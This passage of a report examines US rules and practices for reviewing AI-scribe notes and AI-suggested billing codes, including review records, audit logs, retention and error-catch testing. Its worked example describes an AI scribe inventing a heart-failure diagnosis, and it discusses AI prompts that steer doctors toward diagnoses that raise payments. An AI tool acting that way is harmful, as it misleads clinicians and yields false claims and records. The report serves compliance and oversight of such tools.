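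Neither exclusion would catch a false diagnosis in the note from a real visit. If Hale had belonged to a Medicare Advantage plan, his heart failure code would have passed because it would have come from a face-to-face appointment with a signed note.

### Prompts that add a diagnosis

OIG warns about AI in the same list. In the passage that Murphy reproduces, OIG describes queries to physicians through the records system, "including prompts generated by artificial intelligence algorithms", as potentially abusive when they are used to add diagnoses that raise a risk score although the patient doesn't have the condition, or although it made no difference to the patient's care.

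The second half of that description is broader than the first. Ms Cole's blood count was normal, so she did not have anaemia. Ms Byrne may have had it, but nobody treated or monitored it. OIG's description would have covered both cases if their codes had raised a Medicare Advantage payment.

In both cases, a doctor had to accept the prompt before the diagnosis could reach the claim. OIG doesn't treat that acceptance as a safeguard. It is concerned that the prompt steered the doctor, so a log showing that a doctor clicked "accept" 4,000 times could support the government's case as easily as the provider's. Parker Poe's *OIG Guidance Warns Physician Practices of Compliance Risks* (2026) notes that OIG does not prohibit such tools.

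Two professional bodies have more specific rules on how to word a query, which asks a doctor to clarify the medical record. The American Health Information Management Association (AHIMA) represents people who manage and code medical records, and the Association of Clinical Documentation Integrity Specialists (ACDIS) represents people who send these queries. Under their joint 2022 guidelines, a query is "leading" if the record doesn't support it or if it directs the doctor to a particular diagnosis. A query should present the relevant facts from the record and offer only answers those facts support, along with choices such as "other" and "unable to determine". It should not mention the effect on payment. The guidelines cover prompts from software as well as questions from colleagues.

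Suppose Hale's scribe had correctly recorded "ankle swelling after a flight, resolved in two days" and a separate tool then sent Osei a prompt:

| | Leading prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Facts shown | "Hypertension and ankle swelling" | "Ankle swelling after a long flight, gone within two days" |
| Question | "Add heart failure?" | "Did you reach a diagnosis for the swelling?" |
| Answers offered | "Accept" or "remind me later" | "Yes (please state)", "no diagnosis made" or "unable to determine" |
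| Payment | "Closes one risk-score gap" | No mention |

The leading prompt leaves out the flight and the recovery, which make heart failure less likely. It also gives Osei no way to say no.

A neutral prompt may name a diagnosis if the record supports it. If Hale had also been breathless and a blood test had suggested strain on the heart, the tool could have listed heart failure among several possible answers. A brief swelling alone does not justify listing it. Arguably, the tool had no reason to interrupt Osei, since the swelling had gone and the note was clear.

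Neutral wording does not guarantee a correct diagnosis, because a tired doctor can still choose the wrong answer from a balanced list. A leading prompt can also remind a doctor of a condition that the patient really has. AHIMA and ACDIS address how the question is worded, while OIG is concerned with whether the patient had the condition and whether it affected the care. To catch Ms Byrne's anaemia, a hospital would have to check both the wording of its prompts and what the doctors did after they answered.

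The query guidelines are professional standards, so no government agency fines a hospital just for breaking them. They also include little about how carefully a doctor should read the record before answering. But RACmonitor's *What OIG's New Medicare Advantage Guidance Means for CDI* predicts that OIG's guidance will affect the teams that send these queries, even though OIG wrote it mainly for health plans.

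### Texas's duty to review

Texas comes closest to a general legal duty to review AI-created records. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* took effect on 1 September 2025 and applies to electronic health records that providers prepare from that date. It allows health care practitioners to use AI "for diagnostic purposes" if they act within the scope of their licence, no other law forbids the use, and they review "all records created with artificial intelligence" in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use AI.

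The review duty is a condition of using AI for diagnosis, and it isn't clear that an ambient scribe does that. A vendor would say that its product only documents what the doctor decided. On that reading, a Texas doctor who used a scribe and no other AI would have no duty to review under this law. But a scribe that writes "heart failure" when the doctor has not diagnosed it has produced a diagnosis, whatever its purpose. The word "all" may also mean that a doctor who uses one AI tool to suggest diagnoses and another to write notes has to review what both produce. The Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use* summarises the condition as a review of "any records generated by AI". A cautious clinic would follow the broad reading, because its doctors should be reading their notes anyway.

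The law places this duty on practitioners. It does not require a coder to check an AI-suggested billing code, and this provision does not seem to cover autonomous coding of a note that a doctor has properly reviewed.

The legislature set no procedure of its own for the review and left its content to the Medical Board's record standards. A dispute over whether Osei's skim counted as a review would therefore depend on those standards and on what Osei could show.

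The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and up to $25,000 for a knowing or intentional one. The maximum rises to $250,000 if the violator knowingly or intentionally used protected health information for financial gain. After three or more violations, the regulator can also suspend or revoke a licence. The law doesn't make clear whether each unreviewed note is a separate violation. If it is, a hundred notes negligently signed without review could cost a clinic up to $500,000. If they count as a single continuing violation, the limit for the year would be $5,000.

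### California's exemption for reviewed messages

California instead exempts providers from a disclosure rule if they review the AI-generated messages. The California Legislature's *AB 3030* (2024) requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients to add a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. The rule applies only to messages that involve clinical information (Medical Board of California, 2024), so an appointment reminder needs no disclaimer. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to BCLP's *California Turns to the Use of AI in Healthcare*.

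A message doesn't need the disclaimer if a "human licensed or certified health care provider" has "read and reviewed" it, according to the statute's text in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. A receptionist's check would therefore not be enough. Courts usually assume that each word in a statute adds meaning, so "reviewed" should mean more than "read", but the statute doesn't explain what more a provider has to do.

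An earlier version of the bill, which the California Assembly analysed, had no such exemption. It required the disclaimer even after human review, though the disclaimer could mention that a person had checked the message. Under the final law, a reviewed message needs no disclaimer, so patients may not be able to tell it from one the doctor wrote.

A good argument for that change is that once a doctor has carefully checked a message and adopted it, a warning about AI tells the patient little and may cause needless worry. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have someone qualified read the drafts. But it applies even when the review misses an error. In the portal-message experiment by Biro and colleagues, most of the physicians missed each planted error. If those had been real messages in California, any physician who read and reviewed a faulty draft without catching the error could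 have sent it to the patient without the disclaimer.

AB 3030 covers messages to patients and does not apply to visit notes or bills. In California, Osei's note would not have needed a disclaimer, whether or not anyone had reviewed it. But if the scribe had also drafted a visit summary for Hale, the clinic would have had to add a disclaimer or have a licensed provider review the summary.

Another California measure would require clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgement" when software informs a patient's care. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists and social workers, described the measure in a paper for an August meeting. The wording would protect a clinician whose manager discouraged disagreement with the software. It would not require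 the clinician to read anything, and it concerns care, not billing.

### Coding rules, medical boards and accreditors

Coders have their own review duty, which predates AI tools. Under the official guidelines for ICD-10-CM, the American system of diagnosis codes, coders should review the entire record to establish why the patient came and which conditions the clinician treated. HIPAA, the federal law on health data, makes these guidelines binding. Among national rules, they come closest to requiring coders to look beyond the passage that a coding tool has highlighted.

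But the guidelines also base the code on the clinician's statement that the patient has the condition, and coders don't apply medical criteria of their own. A coder who read every page of Hale's record would have found Osei's signed diagnosis of heart failure and had grounds to code it. The coder could at most have noticed the lack of any drug, test or referral and asked Osei about it.

Medical boards and accreditors have so far written mainly about responsibility and governance. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors, advised that physicians who use AI remain responsible for how they respond to its output. In 2025, the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, issued voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up oversight of their AI tools,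 monitor how well they work and train staff to use them. A hospital could cite this guidance to justify testing its reviewers, but it would have to design the test itself.

### No minimum time, catch rate or form of record

| Rule | Force | Does it require human review? | Detail on how to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare signature rules | Condition of payment | They require a signature on AI-transcribed notes; only student notes come with an explicit duty to review | "Sign and date" |
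| 2027 proposal on unlinked records | Condition of payment, if adopted | No | None |
| OIG's Medicare Advantage guidance | Voluntary | It recommends accuracy checks alongside work that adds codes | Audits and comparisons of coding rates |
| Texas SB 1188 | Binding | Yes, when a practitioner uses AI for diagnosis | Left to the Texas Medical Board's record standards |
| California AB 3030 | Binding | No; it removes a disclosure duty after review | A licensed or certified person must have "read and reviewed" the message |
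| AHIMA and ACDIS query guidelines | Professional standard | No; they govern the question to the doctor | Wording of the query and the answers it offers |
| ICD-10-CM guidelines | Binding | Yes, for coders | Review the entire record |

None of these rules sets a minimum time for reading a note, requires a reviewer to catch a certain share of errors, or prescribes a form for recording the review. A doctor can meet Medicare's signature requirement even if they sign a 600-word note after 15 seconds or miss two-thirds of the errors.

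Regulators have some reason to avoid setting numeric standards for review. A minimum review time that suited a psychiatrist's first assessment would be far too long for a flu vaccination. Requiring reviewers to catch a set share of errors would mean that every small practice had to test its doctors with known errors, and few have the staff for that.

Requiring a record of changes would be easier. Medicare already expects an electronic system to show the original text, the new text, the date and the author whenever someone amends a signed note. CMS could ask for the same information about changes made to an AI draft before the doctor signs it, so that an auditor could see what the software wrote and what the doctor changed. The record would not show whether the doctor had compared the draft with the conversation.

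ASPE, the US health department's planning and evaluation office, has at least looked at tools that could help with that comparison. In February 2026 it prepared a scan of existing research in connection with a proposal from CareCo, a software company. Its topics include how Medicare might pay based on AI-generated documentation and what happened in projects that linked clinical notes to visit transcripts. If Medicare required such a link for payment, an auditor could compare "heart failure, stable" with what Osei told Hale.

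## What should the record of each review contain?

A review record is stored evidence of who checked what, against which source, when, and with what result. After Mr Hale's visit, the clinic had a signed note and a paid claim, which prove only that Dr Osei signed and that Medicare paid. They would have proved little more even if Osei had spent five minutes correcting the draft, because many systems replace the draft with the signed note and keep no record of the corrections.

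US rules don't prescribe a form for this record. The ten fields below would let someone who wasn't involved in a review reconstruct most of it several years later.

| Field | What it proves | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft as produced | What the software wrote before anyone edited it | Whether the draft was right |
| Tool and version | Which software produced the text, so the clinic can find other notes with the same fault | How often that version makes mistakes |
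| Source consulted | That the reviewer opened the transcript or chart, or relied on memory | How carefully the reviewer read it |
| Reviewer and qualification | That the person could judge the question | That the person did so |
| Times opened and signed | The longest the reviewer can have spent in that session | That the reviewer was reading |
| Changes made | What the reviewer corrected | What the reviewer missed |
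| Codes accepted, rejected or removed | Whether the reviewer ever says no to the software | Whether the accepted codes were right |
| Reason for each disputed code | Which evidence the reviewer relied on | Whether the reasoning was sound |
| Final text | What the clinician vouched for | Whether it matches the visit |
| Link to the claim | That the clinic billed from the corrected version | Whether the payer's rules allow the claim |

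The AI's original draft is the most useful field in the record and the one clinics most often lack. Software can compare it with the final text and list every change, so nobody has to describe them. A clinic that doesn't have the draft can only assert that someone made corrections.

Rejected and removed codes need separate entries. A reviewer rejects a code that the software proposed, but removes one that was already in the patient's record or on a claim. OIG objects to one-way chart reviews because they don't remove unsupported codes. HCC Buddy's *OIG's first MA compliance guidance since 1999 names AI EHR prompts* (2026), from a coding-industry site, treats failure to remove an unsupported code as a violation in itself, not only a lapse in good practice. A form with space for additions but not removals could be used as evidence against a provider accused of this violation.

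### Two records of Mr Hale's visit

Suppose the clinic's coding tool reads the scribe's draft as soon as it is finished and proposes codes before the doctor signs. In the first version below, Osei reviews the draft over lunch and a coder checks the codes that afternoon. In the second, Osei signs and the system adds its standard sentence. The details are invented.

| Field | Full record | Nominal record |
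|---|---|---|
| AI draft as produced | Saved 14 October 2026, 09:38. Lists "heart failure, stable, monitor for swelling"; no lung examination | — |
| Tool and version | Scribe 4.2; coding tool 7.1 | — |
| Source consulted | Transcript for the diagnoses and plan; Osei's memory for the examination | — |
| Reviewer and qualification | A. Osei, MD (note); R. Pruitt, certified coder (codes) | A. Osei, MD |
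| Times opened and signed | Osei 12:10 to 12:15; Pruitt 15:02 to 15:06 | Signed 12:10 |
| Changes made | Deleted heart failure. Added "ankle swelling after flight, resolved" and "lungs clear" | — |
| Codes | Accepted: hypertension. Rejected: heart failure, level 4. Entered: level 3. Removed from earlier records: none | — |
| Reasons | Heart failure: "Raised only as something to check if swelling returns. Not diagnosed." Level 4: "One stable chronic illness, one drug renewed." | — |
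| Final text | Version 2, as signed by Osei | Signed note, with heart failure |
| Link to the claim | Claim sent 15 October at level 3, from version 2 | — |
| Attestation | "I checked the diagnoses and plan against the transcript, and the examination from memory." | "I have reviewed and verified this note and confirm that it is accurate." |

An auditor can test the full record by checking whether the transcript, if it still exists, contains Osei's remark about heart failure, and whether the claim matches version 2. The nominal record contains nothing the auditor can test, and it would look the same whether Osei had read every word and overlooked the diagnosis or had signed without reading.

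The entry for the lungs shows why the source field should allow "memory" as an answer. Osei listened to Hale's lungs in silence, so no transcript could confirm the finding. An auditor might reasonably be suspicious of examination findings that a doctor adds hours later, especially if they support a higher payment. This finding did not affect the bill, and the record lists its source as memory.

### Attestations and automatic text

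A blanket attestation, a standard sentence that appears on every note, is weak evidence of review because it appears whether or not anyone reviewed the note. If 50,000 notes all end with "reviewed and verified", no one can tell from those words which notes a doctor checked.

CMS offers model attestation wording for Medicare clinicians whose signature is missing or in doubt. The clinician attests that the entry "accurately reflects signatures/notations that I made", and the wording includes a warning that falsification can bring civil or criminal liability. This suits a note the doctor wrote, but with an AI scribe's note the doctor would be attesting to notations that software made. CMS doesn't require this wording, so a clinic can adapt it to state that AI drafted the entry and what the doctor did with the draft.

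NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* suggests ending a letter with a line that mentions the scribe and says a professional has checked the letter and takes responsibility for it. The guidance also tells clinicians to check the scribe's output every time, soon enough for the review to be meaningful. The line is true if the doctor follows both instructions, but when software adds it to every letter automatically, nobody has confirmed that it is true.

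Suppose Osei signs Hale's note 12 seconds after first opening it, and the system adds "reviewed and verified". The note now contains a false diagnosis and a false description of how Osei checked it, and the clinic's log contradicts that description.

The False Claims Act covers false records as well as false claims, if the record is material to a false claim and the person acted knowingly. Whether a false statement of review would be material is debatable, because Medicare asks for a signature and pays without such a statement. The statement could still damage Osei's credibility on the rest of the chart. A manager who installed the template knowing that doctors signed within seconds would also struggle to call the result an honest mistake.

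A safer attestation names specific acts and lets the reviewer leave out those that didn't happen. Elsayed (2026), in *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems*, suggests a minimum review of the medication list, problems, plan and "key negatives", meaning important symptoms or findings that the patient doesn't have. The signing screen could list those items as unticked boxes, and the note would mention only the ones the doctor selected. A doctor in a hurry can tick four boxes without looking, so wherever it can, the clinic should rely on facts the system records automatically, such as whether Osei opened the transcript.

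### When the doctor changes nothing

A doctor who signs a draft unchanged may still have reviewed it carefully, because some drafts need no correction. The physicians at UC Davis had no concerns about roughly two-thirds of the drafts they rated. If a clinic treated every unchanged note as suspicious, doctors would soon learn to make trivial edits before signing.

Edits don't prove that a reviewer was careful. Physicians in the portal-message experiment edited faulty drafts and still sent the errors. The record therefore has to show what the reviewer changed, because deleting "heart failure" is better evidence of a review than replacing "pt" with "patient".

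When a note is unchanged, the evidence of review has to come from the other fields. If Osei had the draft open for three minutes and looked up two passages in the transcript before signing, that is good evidence of a review, but a signature after 12 seconds with no lookups is poor evidence.

A long run of unchanged notes is stronger evidence of inadequate review than a single unchanged note. If three in ten drafts need a correction, and errors occur independently, the chance that 20 drafts in a row need none is about 1 in 1,250 (0.7²⁰). VMG Health, a consultancy that sells compliance audits, similarly warns that a high acceptance rate for codes can indicate that coders aren't really checking. To find out, the clinic would have to re-examine some of the notes as part of its wider testing programme.

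### Audit logs and saved versions

An audit log is a time-stamped list of actions that a records or billing system keeps automatically. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, sets the standards for certified records software. ONC's *Auditable events and tamper resistance* (2025) requires that the software be unable to change, overwrite or delete log entries, and able to detect tampering. The log must also record enough detail for what ONC calls "forensic reconstruction" of the changes to a patient's chart. Osei could overstate the review in an account written afterwards, but could not change the logged time of the signature.

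ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Overview* (2026) listed these audit-log criteria among those the agency planned to drop. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), came out in late October. Gayed's *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (2026), an investor newsletter, reports that the final rule kept every privacy and security requirement, which would include the logs.

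*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removed the requirement for AI "model cards", which describe how a model was built and tested. To fill in the tool-and-version field, a clinic will therefore depend more on what its vendor agrees to disclose. The clinic should also ask for notice of updates, since the vendor may change the model without changing the version number.

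Even a certified log has gaps. ONC once required systems to support logging how long a user had a record open, but later dropped the requirement. A log may therefore show when Osei opened and signed the draft but not whether Osei closed it in between. Certification also applies to the records system. If Osei edits the draft in the scribe's own app, then sends the finished text to the records system, that system may log only the note's arrival.

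A log usually doesn't contain the words that changed. A draft of ISO 27789, the international standard on audit trails for health records, limits the log to events and assumes that the records system stores the old and new values. So the log can show that Osei edited the note at 12:12, but only saved versions can show that the edit deleted heart failure. The clinic needs both the log and the saved versions, and the first saved version needs to be the scribe's unedited draft.

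Medicare puts only mild pressure on providers to keep earlier versions of notes. CMS calls it a best practice to identify the date and author of each amendment, but tells its contractors that they should not deny a claim for poor record-keeping of this kind alone.

### Labels for AI-written content

Records often move between systems, but their logs usually don't move with them. The standards organisation HL7 publishes FHIR, a widely used format for exchanging health data. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* explains how to mark data that AI has produced or changed.

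Its basic requirement is that any item AI has influenced, whether a whole note or one diagnosis in a list, must carry the label AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"). The label doesn't indicate how much the AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result, so Osei's corrected note and the uncorrected one would carry the same label.

The details go into a separate FHIR entry called Provenance, which records where a piece of data came from. For Hale's note, the entry could list the scribe and its version, the transcript the scribe worked from, the time, and Osei as the person who verified the output. These details cover several of the ten fields in a form another hospital's software can read. But the guide makes Provenance optional, so many labelled notes may not have it.

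Provenance is also a poor fit for some of the fields. It lists the inputs the AI received, which may differ from the source the reviewer consulted. It attaches to existing data, so if Osei rejects heart failure before the system stores it as a diagnosis, there may be nothing for Provenance to attach to. The clinic would still need its own record of rejected codes and the reasons.

The guide is at the trial-use stage, and it doesn't cover HL7's older formats, which many hospitals still use. HL7 describes the labels as declarations by the system that produced the data, and nobody checks them. If a doctor pastes a scribe's text into the chart, the records system may treat it as the doctor's own typing and add no label.

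### What common systems keep

Coding tools usually keep more data than AI scribes do. According to VMG Health, coding and auditing software typically logs every AI recommendation and whether a person accepted or overrode it. McGuireWoods says such systems also commonly store confidence scores and exception reports. The firm advises providers to log their override decisions, review them periodically, and check that their retention rules cover these newer kinds of data.

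AI scribes produce audio, a transcript, a draft and logs for each visit, and Physicians Practice (2026) notes that the vendor holds all of it. Most of it doesn't last long. UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days, and Microsoft keeps those from its Dragon Copilot scribe for up to 90 days, according to Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Majid Afshar, a physician quoted there, says that the edited note stays in the medical record but that the raw AI version shouldn't be kept long term.

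The result is usually a detailed record of the wrong step. In Hale's case, the clinic could prove years later that its coder had accepted the heart failure code, and when, but it could not show where the words "heart failure" had come from because the draft and transcript would no longer exist.

### How long a dispute can take to arrive

A False Claims Act suit must be filed within six years of the violation or within three years of when the responsible federal official learned or should have learned the key facts, whichever is later, but no more than ten years after the violation. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that relators (private parties who sue on the government's behalf) can use the later deadline even when the government doesn't join the case.

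Hale's claim went to Medicare on 15 October 2026, so the ordinary deadline for a suit would be October 2032. If the responsible official learned of the false diagnosis in June 2031, the deadline would move to June 2034. In any case, no suit could start after October 2036. Under UCLA's 14-day retention period, the transcript would be deleted by 28 October 2026. Medicare normally holds an electronic claim for about two weeks before paying it, so the best evidence of what Osei said could be deleted before Medicare paid.

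Other rules set shorter or overlapping periods. McDermott's *All about AI scribes* notes that HIPAA requires providers to keep certain compliance documents for six years, while state law sets the period for medical records. Medicare's rule on returning overpayments also has a six-year lookback period. Medicare Advantage plans must keep their records for ten years and usually require the medical groups they contract with to do the same.

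None of these rules specifically covers a scribe's draft or recording. The schedule below is one reasonable answer.

| Item | How long to keep it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Signed note and amendments | Ten years, or longer if state law requires it | It supports the claim |
| Original draft, review record and codes | Ten years from the claim | They show what the reviewer changed and why |
| Audit log | Ten years from the claim | It confirms the times in the review record |
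| Transcript | 90 days after signature; longer for disputed claims and a random sample | It allows a check against what people said |
| Audio | 30 days after signature; longer only for an open dispute | It settles doubts about the transcript |

Storing drafts costs almost nothing. A 300-word draft takes about two kilobytes, so a clinic with 100,000 visits a year would need roughly 200 megabytes to keep a year's drafts.

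The retention period for transcripts and audio should start when the doctor signs the note, because doctors often take a day or more to sign. Athelas' *Scribe retention policy* describes a scribe that lets a clinic delete its recordings and transcripts after as little as one day. At that setting, many doctors would review their drafts after the recordings and transcripts had been deleted. The scribe deletes nothing until a clinic sets a policy, so a clinic could also keep every recording for years without deciding to.

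### Deleting the audio

A recording contains much more than the claim requires. Hale might mention his daughter's divorce or his debts, and a relative in the room might discuss their own illness. Elsayed warns that voices and background sounds can identify people, and recommends limiting the retention of raw audio where feasible. A breach of stored audio would expose all of this, whereas the signed notes contain only what the doctor thought worth writing down.

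Recording visits also carries legal risk. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI Lawsuit Highlights Importance of Patient Consent* describes an April 2026 class action in which patients allege that Sutter Health and another provider recorded their visits without consent. CTRC's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026), for California practices, suggests a short chart entry stating that someone explained the scribe and that the patient consented or declined. A template that fills in "consented" for every patient has the same weakness as automatic text about review.

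IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient group's summary of an article by Goodman and Morgan in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that most American institutions delete transcripts once the note is final, mainly because they fear malpractice suits. The evidence for "most" is conversations among colleagues, since institutions rarely publish their policies. Goodman and Morgan want hospitals to keep transcripts to measure how often AI scribes make mistakes and whether clinicians notice.

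Some clinics also worry that patients could demand whatever they keep. HIPAA gives patients access to the "designated record set", which includes medical and billing records and anything else a provider uses to make decisions about them. UCSF Health tells patients that its recordings are not part of this set. McDermott is less certain and says it depends on how the provider uses the recording. If a doctor puts off finishing the note because the recording will be available later, the recording may become part of the record by default.

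In August 2026, a Washington state trial judge ruled in *Raphael v. Mantei* that state law didn't entitle a patient to a scribe's recording of a telehealth visit because the recording served an "administrative purpose" (Henry, *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*). The law also exempts material that a provider keeps solely for quality assurance, and that exemption might apply to recordings a clinic keeps to check its notes. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerns a patient's request, not a demand from the government.

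The reason to keep the source transcript is that nothing else can show independently what happened. A signed note isn't proof of its own accuracy, and a doctor won't remember one visit after six years. But the transcript is as likely to hurt the clinic as to help it. Hale's transcript would have proved that the diagnosis was false. A clinic that deletes every transcript to get rid of the evidence about its incorrect claims also loses its defence of the correct ones.

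A compromise is to copy the few lines of transcript relevant to a disputed code into the review record and let the rest expire. For Hale, one sentence would be enough: "If the swelling comes back, we'd want to check for heart failure." It exposes almost nothing private, and the clinic could use it to explain the rejected code for as long as anyone might ask. But reviewers can copy only the lines they thought to look up, so the excerpts can't be used to find errors they missed. Keeping a random sample of full transcripts for longer would help find those errors. A clinic that does so should tell its patients, because many scribes' consent scripts include a promise of early deletion.

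The review record should also stay out of the chart, because another doctor, or the scribe at Hale's next visit, could pick up "heart failure" from a rejected draft stored next to the signed note. Alaap Shah, a lawyer quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, recommends keeping reviewed content in the medical record, putting drafts under a retention policy and storing system logs in a separate governance file. His colleague Flynn warns that keeping too much creates its own legal risk in litigation. That is a good reason not to keep every prompt and confidence score for a decade, but a much weaker reason to discard the draft, because without it the clinic can't show that its doctors correct anything.

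The clinic should put its deletion schedule in writing in advance and be able to pause it. NHS England tells providers to pause deletion when a patient asks for their data, and an American clinic has to do the same once it expects an audit or a lawsuit. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026) notes that each file a scribe creates has its own implications for access and retention. The vendor's contract should therefore let the clinic pause deletion for each type of file and export the files if the contract ends.

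### A version for a small practice

A practice with three doctors and one part-time biller can't fill in ten fields by hand for every visit, but it doesn't need to. The records system already stores the signed note, the signer's name and the time, and the billing system stores the claim. The practice has to add the original draft and a short explanation whenever someone rejects, removes or changes a code.

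For the draft, the simplest solution is a scribe that saves it automatically. If the product doesn't, the doctor can file the untouched text as an unsigned version before editing, where the records system allows that. For the explanation, one line in a shared log is enough:

> 14 Oct 2026, Hale. Heart failure deleted: mentioned only as something to check if swelling returns. Level 4 changed to 3. Checked transcript. AO

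If Osei sees 26 patients a day and disputes a code for three of them, the log takes one minute a day at 20 seconds a line. The practice can record the scribe's version once and update it when the vendor announces a change. It should also turn off any automatic "reviewed and verified" text, which is free, and check the scribe's deletion setting, which the practice may not have chosen itself.

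## How can a provider measure whether its reviews work?

The number of wrong claims a provider sends out depends on how often claims are wrong before review and on the share of those errors that reviewers catch:

errors left = error rate before review × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose 10% of a clinic's 50,000 annual claims are wrong before review, and its reviewers catch one third of them. After review, 10% × (1 − 1/3) = 6.7% of claims are still wrong, or about 3,300 a year. Physicians in the portal-message experiment caught close to one third of errors, but they were doing a different task, so a clinic has to measure its own rate.

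The formula assumes that each wrong claim has one error, that reviewers add no errors of their own, and that every correction reaches the bill. If these assumptions hold, a manager can use it to compare spending on better software with spending on better review. Halving the software's error rate from 10% to 5% would leave 3.3% of claims wrong, the same share as if reviewers caught two thirds of the errors instead of one third.

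A clinic's ordinary records contain corrections, about 1,700 a year in this example, but neither input. From the number of corrections alone, the clinic can't tell whether its reviewers caught a third of 5,000 errors or all of 1,700.

### Seeded errors

A tester can measure how well reviewers catch errors by placing a known number of errors, called seeded errors, in test material and counting how many the reviewers find. If they catch 39 of 60, their catch rate is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 76%. With tests of this size, a clinic that scored 60% last year and 70% this year may not have improved.

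The overall score can also hide poor detection of one kind of error. Suppose the 60 seeded errors included 15 of each kind described earlier, and the reviewers caught 12 inventions, 11 wrong attributions, 11 overstatements and only five omissions. They would score 65% overall while missing two thirds of the omissions. The clinic should therefore report each kind separately and seed errors that resemble the tool's real mistakes.

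The test also needs correct drafts, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. If half the drafts contain an error, reviewers will soon expect one. One faulty draft in ten is more realistic, but a test with 60 faulty drafts then needs 600 drafts in total, which a clinic might spread over ten coders and several months.

Clinicians are harder to test than coders because a doctor checking an AI scribe's note is supposed to remember the visit, while a coder can work from any patient's file. A fair test would have the doctor see an actor playing a patient and, a few hours later, review a draft note containing a deliberate error, but few clinics will do that often.

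A cheaper method uses real errors, so nobody has to plant any. An auditor takes a random sample of visits and compares both the scribe's saved draft and the signed note with the transcript. If 20 of 200 drafts contained a billing error and 13 of those errors are still in the signed notes, the doctors caught seven, or 35%. With only 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 18% to 57%.

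### Keeping test errors out of charts and claims

A seeded error that reached Medicare would be a false claim that the clinic had written on purpose. One that reached a patient's chart could affect treatment. A tester should therefore never edit a live record, even for a minute. A safer procedure has five steps:

1. Copy a closed case or write an invented one, and replace every name, date and number that could identify a patient.
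2. Put the error in the copy. Write down what it is and what a correct reviewer would do, and give that list to someone who isn't taking the test.
3. Load the copy into a test version of the records system that has no connection to billing, prescriptions, the patient portal or other hospitals.
4. Give every invented patient a distinctive surname.
5. After the test, delete the copies and search the live records and billing systems for that surname.

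Reviewers who know they are being tested may look harder than usual, so their scores will probably be too high. To avoid this, a clinic could mix invented patients into a coder's normal queue, after telling staff that it does so from time to time. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Invented patients are harder to remove than these pictures, because a false diagnosis may already have reached a claim, a disease registry or a list of patients to call.

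A clinic that tests coders in the live queue should have at least two independent barriers to keep test claims from being sent, such as a made-up insurer that the billing system can't contact and a permanent hold on the account. If the clinic can't confirm that both work, it should stay in the test system and treat the result as a best case.

### Random audits after review

Seeded tests measure how well reviewers perform. To measure the errors that remain after review, an auditor rechecks a random sample of reviewed claims, preferably against the transcript or another source outside the note.

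If the clinic finds no errors in a random sample of 100 claims, its true error rate could still be near 3%, or 1,500 of its 50,000 claims. At a 3% error rate, a sample of 100 would contain no errors about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). As a rule of thumb, a sample without errors rules out rates above 3 divided by the sample size, so the clinic would need to find no errors in about 300 randomly sampled claims to rule out rates above 1%. This assumes that the auditor misses nothing.

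The sample has to be random for any of this to hold. *Mitigating Risk While Auditing for Revenue Integrity* (2026), the consultancy PYA's handout for a February webinar, distinguishes statistically valid samples from "probe audits", which aren't statistically valid and which an auditor can cherry-pick. A probe can quickly check a suspicion about one coder or code, but its result shouldn't be projected onto all claims. For a valid sample, PYA recommends recording which claims the auditor removed from the list and why, how the auditor sorted the list, and how the random selection worked. It advises against sorting by patient name or date of service. For example, an auditor who took every fiftieth claim from a list in date order could keep selecting claims from the same morning clinic.

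A clinic that has run both an audit and a seeded test can check one against the other. Suppose the audit finds that 7% of claims are wrong after review, and reviewers caught 65% of the errors in the seeded test. If they catch the same share in their normal work, 20% of claims were wrong before review (7% ÷ 0.35). But if a check of the original drafts finds that only 10% were wrong, the reviewers are catching about 30% of errors in their normal work, less than half the rate in the seeded test.

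### Two independent reviewers

Two people who check the same batch of claims separately can estimate how many errors both of them missed. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the errors in the batch, then 24 is 60% of the total:

estimated total = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

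Together they found 36 different errors, which leaves about four that neither found. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from the share of marked fish in a second catch.

The estimate is too low if both reviewers miss the same hard cases. Suppose the batch contained another 20 errors like the one in Mr Hale's claim, where the note supports the code but what happened at the visit doesn't. Two coders who read only the notes would miss all 20. Their lists would still share 18 errors and the estimate would still be 40, although the true total was 60. The first coder would seem to have caught 75% of the errors but would have caught 50%.

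The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer looks mainly for omissions and the other for inventions, their lists will barely overlap and the calculation will count errors that don't exist. The same happens if each reviewer flags doubtful cases that the other considers correct, which is likely because clinicians agreed poorly on what counts as a documentation error. The reviewers should agree on what counts as an error before they compare lists, and at least one of them should have the transcript.

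### How OIG projects a sample onto thousands of claims

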